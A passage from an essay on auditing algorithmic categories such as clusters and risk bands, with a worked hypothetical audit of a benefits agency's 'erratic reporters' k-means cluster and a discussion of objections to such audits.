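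| Rate per inspection | Do members break more rules, or do inspectors check them more? | All inspections, including those that found nothing | Violations per inspection | Retrain |
| Overrides, appeals and exits | Can anyone get out? | Case files | Share who leave by each route | Attach consequences |
| Register of reuse | Who else relies on the label? | Contracts and data transfers | Number of outside users, and share of their copies out of date | Record, reuse elsewhere |
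| Expiry date | Does anyone still know the evidence? | Renewal files | Share of renewals with new evidence | Forget the origin |

The easiest test is to check the record of choices behind the categories. In a guide to machine-learning datasets, Ciston (2025) stresses that a dataset's variables result from decisions by its makers and users, and recommends datasheets, which explain how and why the data were collected. An auditor would want the same for the clusters, including the versions that the analyst tried and dropped. Even a thorough record can mislead, since people write down reasons after the event, and a well-documented category can do as much harm as any other.

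For the regrouping test, the analyst should not know the old names and should be free to find a different number of groups. A low index suggests that the groups were never firm, but it can't show whether they harmed anyone. The test makes little sense for risk bands, because nobody claims to have discovered them. For risk bands, the auditor can instead move each cut-off slightly and count how many people change band.

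Borderline cases are easy to find when a category is a band of scores with a cut-off, because a regression discontinuity study can compare people just above and below it. In a cluster, they are the people almost equally far from two centroids. Auditors who compare only borderline cases learn little about members near the middle of the cluster, who may be treated much more harshly. They will also miss the category's effect if staff treat all borderline cases alike.

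Handling a random sample without the label shows its effect across the whole group, which makes this the most informative of the eight tests and the hardest to get permission for. Leakage makes the label look less harmful than it is, because staff may guess it from the rest of the file and a housing office with its own copy will go on using it.

Counting violations per inspection corrects for more frequent visits to one group, as in the earlier example of clusters A and B, but not for more thorough searches. An inspector who expects to find something in a "high-risk" household may open more drawers. To check for this, the auditor could have a second inspector, who doesn't know the label, repeat some of the visits.

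Staff may seldom override a system because its labels are good or because they defer to it. An auditor can tell which by removing the labels from a sample of files, asking staff to classify the people in them, and comparing their answers with the system's. If staff disagree with the system on 20% of files but override only 1% of its labels, they are deferring. The auditor should also check whether people who formally request an alternative to the system get one. New York's draft hiring rules of 2022 required employers to tell applicants how to request a different selection process, but did not require them to provide one. In a comment on the draft, Mike Fetzer asked why anyone should have to explain how to request something that an employer need not offer.

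A register of reuse depends on people reporting what they do. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools. An agency that has forgotten about an old field in its database will not declare it. An auditor could add a few fictitious people to the file and see where their names turn up. That would catch direct copies, but not another organisation's model that had learned from the label and no longer stored it.

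An expiry date means somebody has to make the case again. Wachter's proposed "right to reasonable inferences" suggests that the case should explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. Renewal can still become a formality, because a reviewer who finds one problem where another finds 17 will renew nearly everything.

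### An audit of 10,000 claimants

A hypothetical agency pays housing benefit to 10,000 people. Three years ago a contractor used k-means to sort them into four clusters by changes of address, changes in reported income, days late with forms, and calls to the helpline. Each January the agency reassigns everyone to the cluster whose original centroid is nearest. It named the smallest cluster, which has 1,000 members, "erratic reporters". When one of them reports a change, the agency holds her payments until an officer has checked it. The agency's treatment of the other three clusters differs only in how often inspectors visit and which reminder letters people get.

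A conventional audit finds nothing wrong. Half of the claimants are women, and 9.7% of women and 10.3% of men are in the "erratic reporters" cluster. The shares for different ethnic groups are similarly close. Inspectors also find more overpayments in this cluster than in any other, so the category seems to work.

The auditor starts with the record of choices. The contractor's report says the variables were chosen because they were the only ones available for everybody, and that there are four clusters because the agency had four teams. Nobody can say who came up with the label "erratic reporters". To check regrouping, the auditor runs k-means again on this year's data. Of the 10,000 claimants, 5,900 land in the new cluster that best matches their old one, but many would have done so by chance, and the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for this, is only 0.22. Among the erratic reporters,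 just 400 of 1,000 land in the matching cluster.

Next come last year's 1,000 inspections. Inspectors picked people at random within each cluster but visited some clusters far more than others:

| Cluster | Claimants | Inspections | Overpayments found | Per 100 claimants | Per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 4,000 | 100 | 8 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Variable earners | 3,000 | 200 | 22 | 0.7 | 11 |
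| Frequent movers | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Erratic reporters | 1,000 | 500 | 60 | 6.0 | 12 |

Erratic reporters seem to have 30 times as many overpayments per person as settled claimants, but only one and a half times as many per inspection. Even that second difference, four percentage points, is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 10, because inspectors visited so few settled claimants.

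The auditor then compares 300 people just inside the erratic cluster with 300 just outside it. In the first group, 15% fall behind with their rent within a year, compared with 11% in the second. The interval for this difference runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

To get a clearer answer, the agency agrees to handle 250 erratic reporters, drawn at random, without the label for a year. Officers don't see it, and nobody holds these people's payments. (Assume that nobody stops claiming during the year. A real auditor would have to keep following those who did, because if held payments drove the worst-off away, the labelled group would look healthier than it was.)

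| After one year | Without the label (250) | With the label (750) |
|---|---|---|
| Behind with the rent | 25 (10%) | 135 (18%) |
| Again assigned to "erratic reporters" | 150 (60%) | 600 (80%) |

The difference in arrears is 8 points, with an interval from about 3 to 13. The second row matters more for hardening, because people whose payments stop ring the helpline to ask why, and helpline calls are one of the four variables. The label therefore helps produce the behaviour that keeps people in the cluster, and a model retrained on these data would identify the cluster more easily.

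Holding payments might still be justified if it prevented overpayments. The auditor checks all 250 unlabelled people and a random 250 of the others, and finds 30 overpayments in the first group and 28 in the second. The audit shows no sign of a large reduction, though a sample of this size could miss one of several percentage points.

Officers moved 12 of the 1,000 people to another cluster during the year. Nine people appealed, six of them successfully. Those nine presumably had strong cases, so others might not do as well, but the letter about held payments doesn't mention the cluster, which is enough to explain why so few appealed. The register of reuse lists two outside users. The city's housing office receives the label every night and asks erratic reporters for a larger deposit. The category has no expiry date, and a debt collector is still working from last January's list, on which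 about one name in five is out of date.

The agency should stop holding payments. If the label affects all 1,000 members as it affected the 750, it puts about 80 people a year into arrears who would otherwise have paid their rent, and the saving is too small to detect. The agency should also tell the housing office and the debt collector to delete their copies, and spread its inspections more evenly so that next year's figures are useful. It should not use helpline calls as an input to any later model. The auditor has no strong case against the other three clusters, since a reminder letter does little harm. However, the agency could send people a letter about reporting a new address without first classing them as frequent movers.

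"Erratic reporters" meets three of the four conditions for a binding category. It has consequences, two outside bodies rely on it, and its members can't easily contest it. Whether it meets the fourth, persistence, is still unknown because nobody had challenged the evidence until now. If the housing office is still asking for larger deposits in two years, the category will meet all four.

### Objections

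By the time anyone orders an audit, everyone may already have a label, which leaves no unlabeled group for comparison. A bank's records, for example, can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. The best remedy is to leave a random sample of people unlabeled when the system starts, or to introduce the system in some offices earlier than in others. Records from before the system can also help, as Eppel and colleagues showed for Austria. Removing the label later, as the invented agency did, is only a partial substitute, because it shows the effect of losing a label after three years, when some people will already have debts because of it.

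Another objection is that withholding a label may withhold help, which is a serious problem when the help works. In the earlier hospital example, nurses' calls prevented 20 return visits among 100 high-risk patients, so hiding the warning for ten of them would lead to about two extra return visits. A hospital might accept that to find out whether the calls work, but not if the outcome were death. When there are too few places for everyone who qualifies, drawing lots gives the auditor a comparison group without reducing the number of people who get help. The objection is weak when the label mainly brings a burden, as in the invented agency, where the unlabelled claimants were better off. Institutions often don't know whether a label mainly helps or burdens people. Wisconsin used its dropout warnings for about a decade, and the best study could not establish whether they helped.

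Any right of appeal requires telling people their label, which may change how they behave. Bauer and Gill found that borrowers who wrongly heard that a model expected them to be selfish returned less money. People may also try to get a label they want. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care and exaggerates her symptoms, or says she has nobody at home. But secrecy also does harm, as the nine appeals suggest. The agency could leave out the label and give the facts: "We held your payment because you reported three changes of income since March." A claimant can check and dispute that without being told what kind of person she is. If the agency is unsure about the effect, it can randomly send each claimant one of two versions of the letter and compare the results. Exaggeration is harder to prevent, and an agency may reasonably keep the exact cut-off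 secret.

The last objection is the hardest to answer. An audit that reports every year on erratic reporters gives them a row in a table, a trend and probably an official responsible for them. boyd describes how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 deliberately made race, colour, religion, sex and national origin part of the state's infrastructure, because people needed data on those categories to prove discrimination. That was a good reason, and a similar one applied to the Dutch students, since nobody could have shown how DUO's rule affected them without official statistics on family origin. There is no comparable reason to make a cluster from a contractor's report permanent. Auditors can lower the risk of that happening by numbering their clusters instead of naming them, keeping them out of people's files, and deleting them when the audit is over. They can't remove the risk altogether, because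 somebody has to keep using a category until its effects are known.
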